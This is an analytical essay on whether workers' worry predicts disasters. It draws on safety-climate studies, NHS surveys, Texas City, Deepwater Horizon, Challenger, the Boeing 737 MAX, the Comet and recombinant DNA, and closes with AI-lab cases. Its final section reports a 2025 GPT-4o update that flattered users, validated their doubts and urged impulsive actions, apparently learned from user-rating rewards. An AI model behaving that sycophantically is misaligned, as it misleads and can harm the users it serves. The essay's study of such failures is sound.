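Michael Christian and colleagues combined many such studies in a 2009 meta-analysis. Of the personal and workplace factors they examined, a work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. That supports using staff opinion to help identify dangerous workplaces.

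A warning also has to come before the harm, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted future injuries. The link between climate and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which is a disadvantage if a company wants a long lead time.

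If a worker loses a finger, colleagues may conclude that the company does not care about safety, and the next questionnaire will then show a poor safety climate. The poor score may still predict more injuries if the machine remains unguarded, but the accident log would have predicted them too. To be useful as an early warning, a survey has to provide information that the accident record does not.

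Many studies cannot separate the effect of safety climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on how workers rate the climate. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* analysed a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, of whom 34% described their workplace's safety climate as unfavourable and 77 had been injured in the past year. The survey asked about both at once, so some of the 77 may have formed their opinion of the climate because they were injured.

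Under-reporting can also hide a real link. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research by Probst and colleagues that found accidents were under-reported more where the climate was poorer. A low count may therefore mean that staff are not reporting accidents, as with the medication errors that Edmondson studied. The same article cites work by Nielsen and colleagues concluding that changes in climate can lead to changes in accident rates, so the influence probably runs both ways.

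These studies mostly count ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, which are common enough to analyse. An unfavourable climate may be a weaker predictor of explosions, which depend on things like corroded pipes and broken gauges that many employees never see.

### Staff surveys and hospital deaths in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) comes close to running the quarterly poll imagined at the start. It asks staff how likely they would be to recommend their own organisation to friends and family who needed treatment. *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality* (Borrelli, Birch and Spencer, 2023) compared the answers with a mortality index at 128 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, over 12 quarters from April 2016 to March 2019. The index divides the number of patients who died by the number expected to die given how ill they were.

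Hospital trusts whose staff were more willing to recommend them had slightly lower mortality. Patients' recommendations were not significantly related to mortality, perhaps because about 95% of patients recommended their hospital at almost every trust. Staff apparently knew something that patients did not, but the effect was tiny. If the staff recommendation and mortality figures are both proportions, as the summary statistics suggest, a trust where 10 more staff in every 100 would recommend the care had about 3 fewer deaths for every 1,000 expected. The full statistical model explained only about 4% of the variation in mortality.

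A difference that small would not help decide which hospital to inspect. The study also did not test whether staff opinion fell before mortality rose. Poor staffing could both make employees unhappy and kill patients. *The friends and family test*, an interview study about the same question, notes that the direction of causation is hard to establish in this kind of research.

The NHS data contain a good example of a false alarm. On average, 80.0% of staff recommended their trust in the April to June quarter, but only 70.0% did in October to December. In the later quarter, the question was part of the longer annual staff survey, which 43.8% of staff answered, compared with an average of 18.8% across all quarters. Borrelli and colleagues suspect that dissatisfied employees ignored the shorter survey used in the other quarters. Winter pressure may explain some of the drop, since the annual survey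 always came at the same time of year. The full-year average stayed at 76.8% for three years.

Departures may be informative too. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* found that trusts where more nurses and senior doctors left had higher mortality, and that the link was stronger for nurses. Like CONCERN, turnover data record what staff do. But losing nurses can harm patients directly by leaving a ward short-handed, so the link does not show that those who left had foreseen danger.

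### A regulator's risk score

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, once tried to combine many such signals. Its *Intelligent Monitoring* tool used about 150 indicators for each trust, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys, whistleblower reports and staff flu vaccination rates. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The tool added up the scores without weighting them, divided the sum by the worst possible total, and placed the trust in one of six bands.

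*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with 103 inspections carried out over the next two years by large teams of specialists. Inspectors gave one of the two lowest ratings to 39 of the 50 trusts in the three higher-risk bands (78%) and to 43 of the 53 in the lower-risk bands (81%). The higher-risk bands therefore included 48% of the trusts that received those ratings (the hit rate) and 52% of the trusts that did not (the false alarm rate), so the scores did no better than chance.

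The tool was a little better at finding the worst trusts, which inspectors rated "inadequate". Of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band, 6 were inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76. Being in that band therefore raised a trust's probability of being inadequate from about 13% to 22%, but the tool still missed more than half of the inadequate trusts, and the result could fairly easily be due to chance. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that 73% of its classifications were correct on this test, but labelling every trust "not inadequate" would have been right 87% of the time.

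The study tested only the total score, so the failure does not show that staff surveys are worthless. If staff at one trust were terrified but everything else looked normal, their answers would have been a small part of a score built from 150 equally weighted indicators. Griffiths and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that figures for a whole trust may be too coarse to reveal one bad department and that inspectors may judge different things from those the indicators measure. A lab that made its staff poll one of many indicators on a dashboard would risk missing a warning in the same way.

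Of the 103 ratings inspectors gave to trusts, 82 were unsatisfactory. When problems are that common, targeting inspections saves little effort, and Griffiths and colleagues thought it might be better to keep inspecting every trust in turn or to choose trusts at random.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. A few months earlier, the refinery's manager had hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study its safety culture. More than 1,000 people answered a questionnaire, and the consultants interviewed over 100. Their January 2005 report described exceptional fear among workers of a catastrophic accident. It linked the danger to production pressure and understaffing.

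The survey seems to have warned of the disaster about two months before it happened, but the workers already had good reason to be afraid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) records that a neglected pipe ruptured in March 2004 and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. A contractor fell to his death in May, and in September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. The survey came after these accidents, so it partly measured their effect, as Beus and colleagues would have predicted.

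BP's managers could have reached the same conclusion without a survey. In 2003, auditors had judged the refinery's infrastructure and assets to be in poor condition. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager (process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks) told colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of that year's process safety losses across BP's refineries.

When a senior BP executive visited in July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. That rate counts harm to individual workers and can improve while pipes corrode. The survey was probably most valuable as a reason to distrust this reassuring figure, because it showed that the people nearest the equipment did not believe they were safe.

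To judge how informative the fear at Texas City was, we would need results from the same survey at BP's other refineries before the explosion. The closest substitute is an independent panel's later finding, reported by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, of "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. If workers at all five had been equally frightened, the survey would have correctly shown that BP was a dangerous company, but not which refinery would explode or when.

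### Deepwater Horizon

The survey before the Deepwater Horizon disaster has a small comparison group. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, had commissioned Lloyd's Register, a firm that assesses industrial and shipping risks, to study the safety culture on four of its rigs. According to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP's summary of The New York Times's account, two inspectors were aboard Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the explosion, and held interviews and focus groups with at least 40 workers.

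*Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010) quotes a Times report that workers told inspectors they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig". Some thought equipment had become unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. About 54% of workers on Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across all four rigs, according to Energy Voice.

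If the inspectors spoke to equal numbers on each rig, about 39% of workers on the other three feared reprisals. The share on Deepwater Horizon would then be about 15 percentage points higher. With only about 40 people from each rig, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 18 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it was real, nobody who saw the four results in March 2010 could have concluded that only one of the rigs was about to explode.

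Transocean's crews elsewhere had similar complaints. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports, from a leaked document, that British inspectors who visited four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009 found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", though they also praised its training and support. Fear of reprisals seems to have been a lasting feature of the company, including on these rigs, which did not explode. That fear is a reason to reform the company but a poor guide to when an accident will happen.

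The survey also found that almost everyone aboard felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action, if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig", according to Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). Transocean stressed that the results were favourable overall about how managers ran safety on board. These results can be consistent with the survey's bad news, because a crew may trust its supervisors to fix a loose railing and still think it pointless to challenge a maintenance budget set onshore. Engineers at a lab might likewise speak freely within their team but say nothing about a launch date that the chief executive has chosen, and a single survey question about speaking up would not detect the difference.

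Energy Voice reports that Transocean ordered its review after a series of serious accidents and near misses, and the Texas City survey followed three deaths. If companies survey their workers mainly when something is already wrong, there will be too few surveys from years without serious incidents to calculate a false alarm rate.

### What a ward has that a lab lacks

The accuracy of nurses' worry can be measured because nurses see so many cases. The Mayo study recorded 169 rapid response calls, transfers and resuscitations on just four units. If danger is as rare as in the earlier example, polling ten labs every quarter for five years would cover about four dangerous quarters, and people would probably disagree about which four they were.

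Nurses also learn quickly whether they were right. Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite research on expert intuition which holds that people learn to recognise patterns by seeing them repeatedly and getting rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse who worries about a patient on Monday evening will usually know by Tuesday whether there was cause. A lab employee who thinks the company is heading for catastrophe may wait years, and if nothing happens, will not know whether the fear was mistaken or the company was lucky. Patients are also alike enough for last year's experience to help with this year's. Each new AI model can do things its predecessors could not, so even an employee who judged earlier models well may misjudge the next one.

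A false alarm on a hospital ward causes little disruption. Mayo nurses called a clinician 1,314 times, and the clinician came to the bedside 686 times, presumably for a short visit in most cases. Hospitals can therefore tolerate many false alarms, but a lab could not if its only response to worry were to halt a training run.

Some work inside a lab does resemble nursing. Engineers who supervise AI agents may watch hundreds of runs a week, rate their unease about each one, and learn within hours whether the agent broke a rule. A lab could score those ratings as the Mayo Clinic scored its nurses' worry, and calculate hit rates and false alarm rates after a few months. It could not score the general fears of its whole staff this way.

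## Disasters outside AI, with and without internal alarm

Frontier labs have had too few disasters for anyone to compare their staff's general fears with what followed. Other industries have had more, and official inquiries have published much of what employees wrote and said beforehand. In most of the famous cases, staff warned of the danger and managers went ahead anyway. To judge how well staff concern predicts disasters, we also need disasters that staff did not foresee and cases in which staff raised an alarm and no disaster followed.

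| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alarmed | Challenger, 1986; Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 (in part) | Recombinant DNA research, 1974 and 1975 |
| Staff not alarmed | US housing crash, 2007 to 2009; de Havilland Comet, 1954 | Most projects, most of the time |

Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, where surveys found frightened workers before the explosions, belong in the same box as Challenger.

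### Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint apart, which loosened the seal.

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected almost immediately. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray also drafted memos that his colleague John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first said that a leak could cause "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to Miller.

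An O-ring seal from a booster joint came back burned from the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, and such damage became common from 1984. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the booster motors, warned the company's vice president of engineering of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the other engineers working on the seals, but he later said to the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that he had not voiced this concern "to the right people".

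On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and cold rubber is slower to close a gap. The commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs that evening's teleconference from testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

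Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer for half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol changed its recommendation. Challenger broke apart the next day. Lund later testified that Thiokol had been trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally it had to show the motor was ready.

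The engineers knew about the danger, worried about it and spoke up. Ebeling called his colleagues together about 21 hours before the launch, easily early enough to postpone it, though a redesign would have had to start years earlier. But the two senior NASA managers responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

The engineers also had better evidence than they used. That evening, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage and saw no pattern. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights. Seals in the type of joint that later failed had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven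 damaged ones. The commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, so the true odds are somewhat less impressive, but the pattern is still strong. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden it, just as studying only disasters hides a signal's false alarms.

### What the engineers and managers estimated

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

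NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than 1 in a million.

The engineers were far closer, but they did not all agree. For failures of the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. A board that polled only Rocketdyne's engineers would have received a much lower estimate of the risk than one that polled only Marshall's, even though both groups knew the engines well.

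The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, made one of the more realistic estimates by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, he found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and preferred to rely on engineering judgment. Feynman asked why, in that case, their figure was so far from their own engineers' judgment. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the lack of formal estimates to the Apollo programme, when NASA gave up risk analysis because the estimated risks were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid public concern.

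Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) uses a later NASA reconstruction that puts the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. If so, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low. The 1 in 12 figure may be somewhat too high, since it implies only about a 12% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the real risk. The rest came mainly from dangers that people properly understood only after those dangers had destroyed a shuttle. Even staff who speak freely are unlikely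 to give such dangers the right weight.

### How engineers came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that engineers and managers had both accepted O-ring damage as tolerable for years before the Challenger disaster. In the popular account, the engineers were frightened and the managers ignored them. Vaughan calls this shared acceptance the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on the launch decision popularised the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

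Vaughan writes that a flight with O-ring damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the cause. When something worse than usual happened, the circumstances seemed so odd that they did not expect a repeat. Eventually damage was so frequent that it seemed a normal part of how the machine worked. NASA halted flights for faults it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not see the O-rings that way.

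The testimony supports her. Boisjoly told the commission that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures, because tests showed that the O-rings would hold during the first moments of ignition. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's Allan McDonald argued for a delay, but seven weeks earlier he had asked NASA to close its file on O-ring erosion, even though the problem was unsolved.

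Feynman gives the example of a flight on which gas burned into a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The engineers did not design the beam to crack, so the crack means they have misunderstood something, and the next crack may go deeper.

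The O-rings' record made the damage look harmless. In the commission's table of 24 flights before the accident, 14 show heat or damage at the seals, and 13 of those were followed by another safe flight. Anyone who predicted disaster after every such flight would have been wrong 13 times out of 14, but a roughly 7% chance of killing the crew would have been more than enough reason to stop flying.

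The commission thought the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. But Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and that the question is how they judged the risk. On her account, a better reporting channel would have passed the same reassuring judgement upwards.

Each is persuasive about a different period. Before January 1986, a poll of NASA and its contractors might well have found a few very worried engineers and a large majority who thought the seals acceptable. But on the evening before the launch, engineers who had accepted earlier flights asked to postpone this one. Moore and Aldrich did not hear about that change, which was much more informative than the engineers' long-standing unease.

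NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. For years, foam had been falling off shuttle fuel tanks and hitting the craft, but flights kept returning safely. In 2003 a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager said "We were comfortable with it" and discounted foam as the likely cause, holding up a piece of about the same size.

### Boeing: worried about something else

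Boeing staff gave warnings before the 737 MAX crashes, but the best-known warnings were not about the fault that caused them. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, false data from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

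Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton that assembled the aircraft. In the summer of 2018 he told Boeing's leaders that the pace of production was endangering safety and advised them to halt the line. He complained of exhausted workers, late parts and failed tests. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then, on 19 February 2019, to every member of the board. No director answered him, and the second plane crashed less than three weeks after he wrote to the board.

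The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. His warning therefore does not clearly count as a correct prediction. Pierson had not worked on the design and did not know about its central flaws, including MCAS. Stopping the production line, as he advised, would have reduced deliveries but left those flaws in every plane already flying.

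An internal survey in November 2016 came somewhat closer. Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, employees who check the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while they were working on the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were part of the process that should have caught the flaw in MCAS, and the survey took place almost two years before the first crash. A regulator who saw the results would have had good reason to inspect how Boeing was certifying its aircraft. But the survey asked about pressure, so the results did not show which system was dangerous. Nobody could tell whether 39% was unusual for Boeing without the same figures for its other aircraft or for earlier years.

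A few people came close to identifying the fatal fault. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. In December 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Neither led Boeing to connect MCAS to the plane's second sensor before the crashes. The engineer may not have felt especially worried. A poll asking thousands of Boeing employees how worried they were would have collected many complaints about schedules and could easily have missed this engineer.

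Pierson and the worried representatives may still have noticed something relevant. The committee describes cost and schedule pressure in both the design and production of the MAX, and that pressure may have both exhausted factory workers and discouraged engineers from revisiting MCAS. General concern about how a company makes decisions can therefore be justified even if the disaster comes from a part of the company that the worried employees never saw. Anyone who scores staff concern has to decide in advance whether such a case counts as a correct warning. Counting it makes the signal look more reliable, but then nearly any complaint at a company that later has an accident will count too.

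### The housing crash

The Wall Street employees who bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors were supposed to understand the risk, so they were well placed to see the US housing crash coming. The official inquiry into the financial crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" beforehand, and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which traders called their own products garbage.

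*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether these people had expected the crash by looking at what they did with their own homes. This avoids relying on what they later said they had believed. It also separates their beliefs from their job incentives, since a trader who sells bad securities for a bonus still has reason not to overpay for a house.

The researchers sampled mid-level managers from the attendee list of the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their property deals in public records. They compared the managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing: stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, and lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom, so comparing the managers with them helps to separate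 the effect of beliefs about house prices from the effect of having more money to spend.

The managers did not sell before prices fell in 2007, as some would have if they had foreseen the crash clearly. Nor did they avoid buying more property between 2004 and 2006, as they should have if they had only suspected it. On average they increased their exposure to housing during the boom, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. They did so more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the comparison groups, and managers at firms whose share prices later did badly fared especially poorly.

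The study has several weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether someone who bought a second home had also bet against housing shares. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own purchases reveal little about what they thought of subprime loans. They may have known that many individual loans were bad without expecting prices to fall across the country, which would make the study consistent with the emails. The sample came from a 2006 conference, so it also leaves out anyone who had already become alarmed and left the industry.

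Still, it is good evidence that most insiders were not secretly worried. Even an anonymous poll of these managers in 2005 would probably have found them calm about house prices. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers had. A regulator looking for early warnings might therefore have learned more from property lawyers than from staff at the firms at the centre of the crisis.

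### The Comet

Engineers can also be confident because a test has misled them. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air near Elba. The operator grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with possible causes such as fire. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people.

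Investigators at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin split open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Each flight had weakened the metal a little, until cracks spread from the corners of openings in the cabin. The two Comets that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights.

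De Havilland had known about metal fatigue and had tested for it. A section of cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, which seemed to leave a large margin. But the engineers had earlier subjected the same section to about twice its normal pressure to check its strength. That slightly stretched the metal at its most stressed points and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of planes in service, so the test overstated how long those cabins would last.

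Some de Havilland employee may have had doubts that never reached the records. But the people who knew most about the cabin had a test result that gave them good reason to be confident, so encouraging them to speak up would not have produced a warning. Even after the first crash, when everyone was looking for a fault, they fixed things other than the cabin. If a lab's safety tests have a similar flaw, its staff will probably be unconcerned too.

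### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Over the next two years, researchers found much easier ways to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

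Scientists largely observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules that matched the precautions to the risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within a few years. Nobody has identified a disease outbreak caused by this research.

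The scientists may have been mistaken about the danger, or their precautions may have prevented a disaster. Both explanations fit the years when the precautions were in force, so the period after they were relaxed is more informative. If strict containment had been all that prevented harm, accidents should have followed when ordinary laboratories took up experiments that had once needed special facilities, and they did not. Researchers also tested the fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

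So the fear was probably mistaken for most of the experiments. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the guidelines kept tighter limits on the most worrying work, such as transferring genes for powerful toxins, and nobody knows what would have happened without those limits.

An alarm can be sensible even if it turns out to be mistaken. In 1974 nobody had observed a dangerous new organism or had good evidence against one, and waiting about seven months on certain experiments was a small loss compared with an epidemic. The pause also gave scientists time to plan safer ways to investigate the risk. Thiokol's engineers had much stronger grounds for alarm, since they could show people burned O-rings. But a company can't safely ignore every fear that comes without physical evidence, because the Comet's designers had no physical evidence of danger until a plane broke up.

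Successful alarms are also hard to tell from false ones. When NASA stopped flights to repair the cracked fuel duct, it may have saved a crew, or the duct might have held for another 50 flights. Fixing the duct made it impossible to find out. A new executive who looks back at a series of such alarms may conclude that the staff always exaggerate.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

Once people know that a disaster happened, the warnings before it look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. Participants read a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

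People who had not been told a result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect also appeared when the stated outcome was false. The average probability for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21% to 38% among people told that the Gurkhas had won. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers. People also judged details to be more relevant when they fitted the outcome they had been told.

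Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that people also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of different events during the trips. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An employee who honestly tells an inquiry "I always knew this would go wrong" may be making the same mistake.

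The O-ring memos are better evidence than such recollections because they are dated before the accident. Hindsight can still exaggerate how much they stood out. In 1983 a NASA official, Michael Weeks, signed a waiver that let the shuttle keep flying with the joint. He told the commission that people in the programme had then considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had. To judge whether the memos should have alarmed him, we would need to read them alongside all the other concerns NASA's engineers had that year, including those about parts that never failed.

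In a big organisation, an investigator who searches hard enough will nearly always find a warning. Imagine a company of 5,000 people in which each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in any quarter, of writing something that would look prophetic after a particular kind of accident. The chance that at least one of them has done so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The chance that at least one employee has written a warning is the same in a quarter when nothing goes wrong, but nobody reads the emails then. Finding one message that predicted a disaster is therefore almost worthless as evidence that staff concern predicts disasters. It is much harder to attribute to chance when several engineers name the same part, explain how it could fail and ask for a delay, as they did at Thiokol.

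For similar reasons, there are hardly any records of projects where staff were calm and nothing went wrong. Governments do not hold inquiries into uneventful flights, and few people write books about airliners whose designers were rightly confident. False alarms are also under-recorded, unless the people who raised them were as prominent as Berg and his colleagues. The number of cases in each box of the table therefore reflects which events became famous, so nobody can use it to calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

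The cases are more useful as counterexamples. Challenger shows that employees can give a specific and correct warning in time, and the housing crash shows that insiders do not always sense a disaster in their own business. A board cannot assume that it is safe because its staff raise no alarm, or that staff who do raise one have identified the right fault.

A company could estimate how often such alarms are right by studying its own past projects, including those that went well. It would collect what employees wrote in the month before each launch, remove anything that gave away the result, and ask outside reviewers to identify the launches that led to trouble. If the reviewers did no better than chance, they could not use the warnings that seem obvious after an accident to tell dangerous launches from safe ones.

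## Specific warnings inside AI companies and what followed

A lab could test its employees' past warnings blind, but outsiders cannot, because they see only the few warnings that become public. Most became public because harm followed or somebody went to the press. Each is still worth examining because it shows who noticed a problem, whom they told and what the company did.

### A model that felt slightly off

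In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

Before each update, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new version in what they informally call a "vibe check". This time some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and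 it chose to launch.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said the launch was "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the most independent evidence OpenAI had. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI used the same kind of rating to measure success in the trial, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. The testers, who were model designers, judged it partly against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

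We don't know how often testers' impressions like these are right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account covers only the one that went wrong. If testers had also felt uneasy about most of the others and nothing bad had followed, the decision to launch was more reasonable than it looks now. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on this kind of evidence, even when the figures look good. This should catch more bad updates, though it will also delay some good ones.

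### A user whom staff wanted to report

On 10 February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, six people at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account after she described, over several days, scenarios involving gun violence.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do about the suspect's messages. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account, and said after the shooting that the activity had not met its criterion for a referral to police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

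Accounts differ on who made that decision and why. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, retells the Journal's story as if the dozen employees had themselves decided against calling the police, which would make it a disagreement among colleagues rather than a warning that leaders rejected. In September 2026, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 complaints. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

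Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not dispute that some employees had wanted to go to the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits by victims and families.

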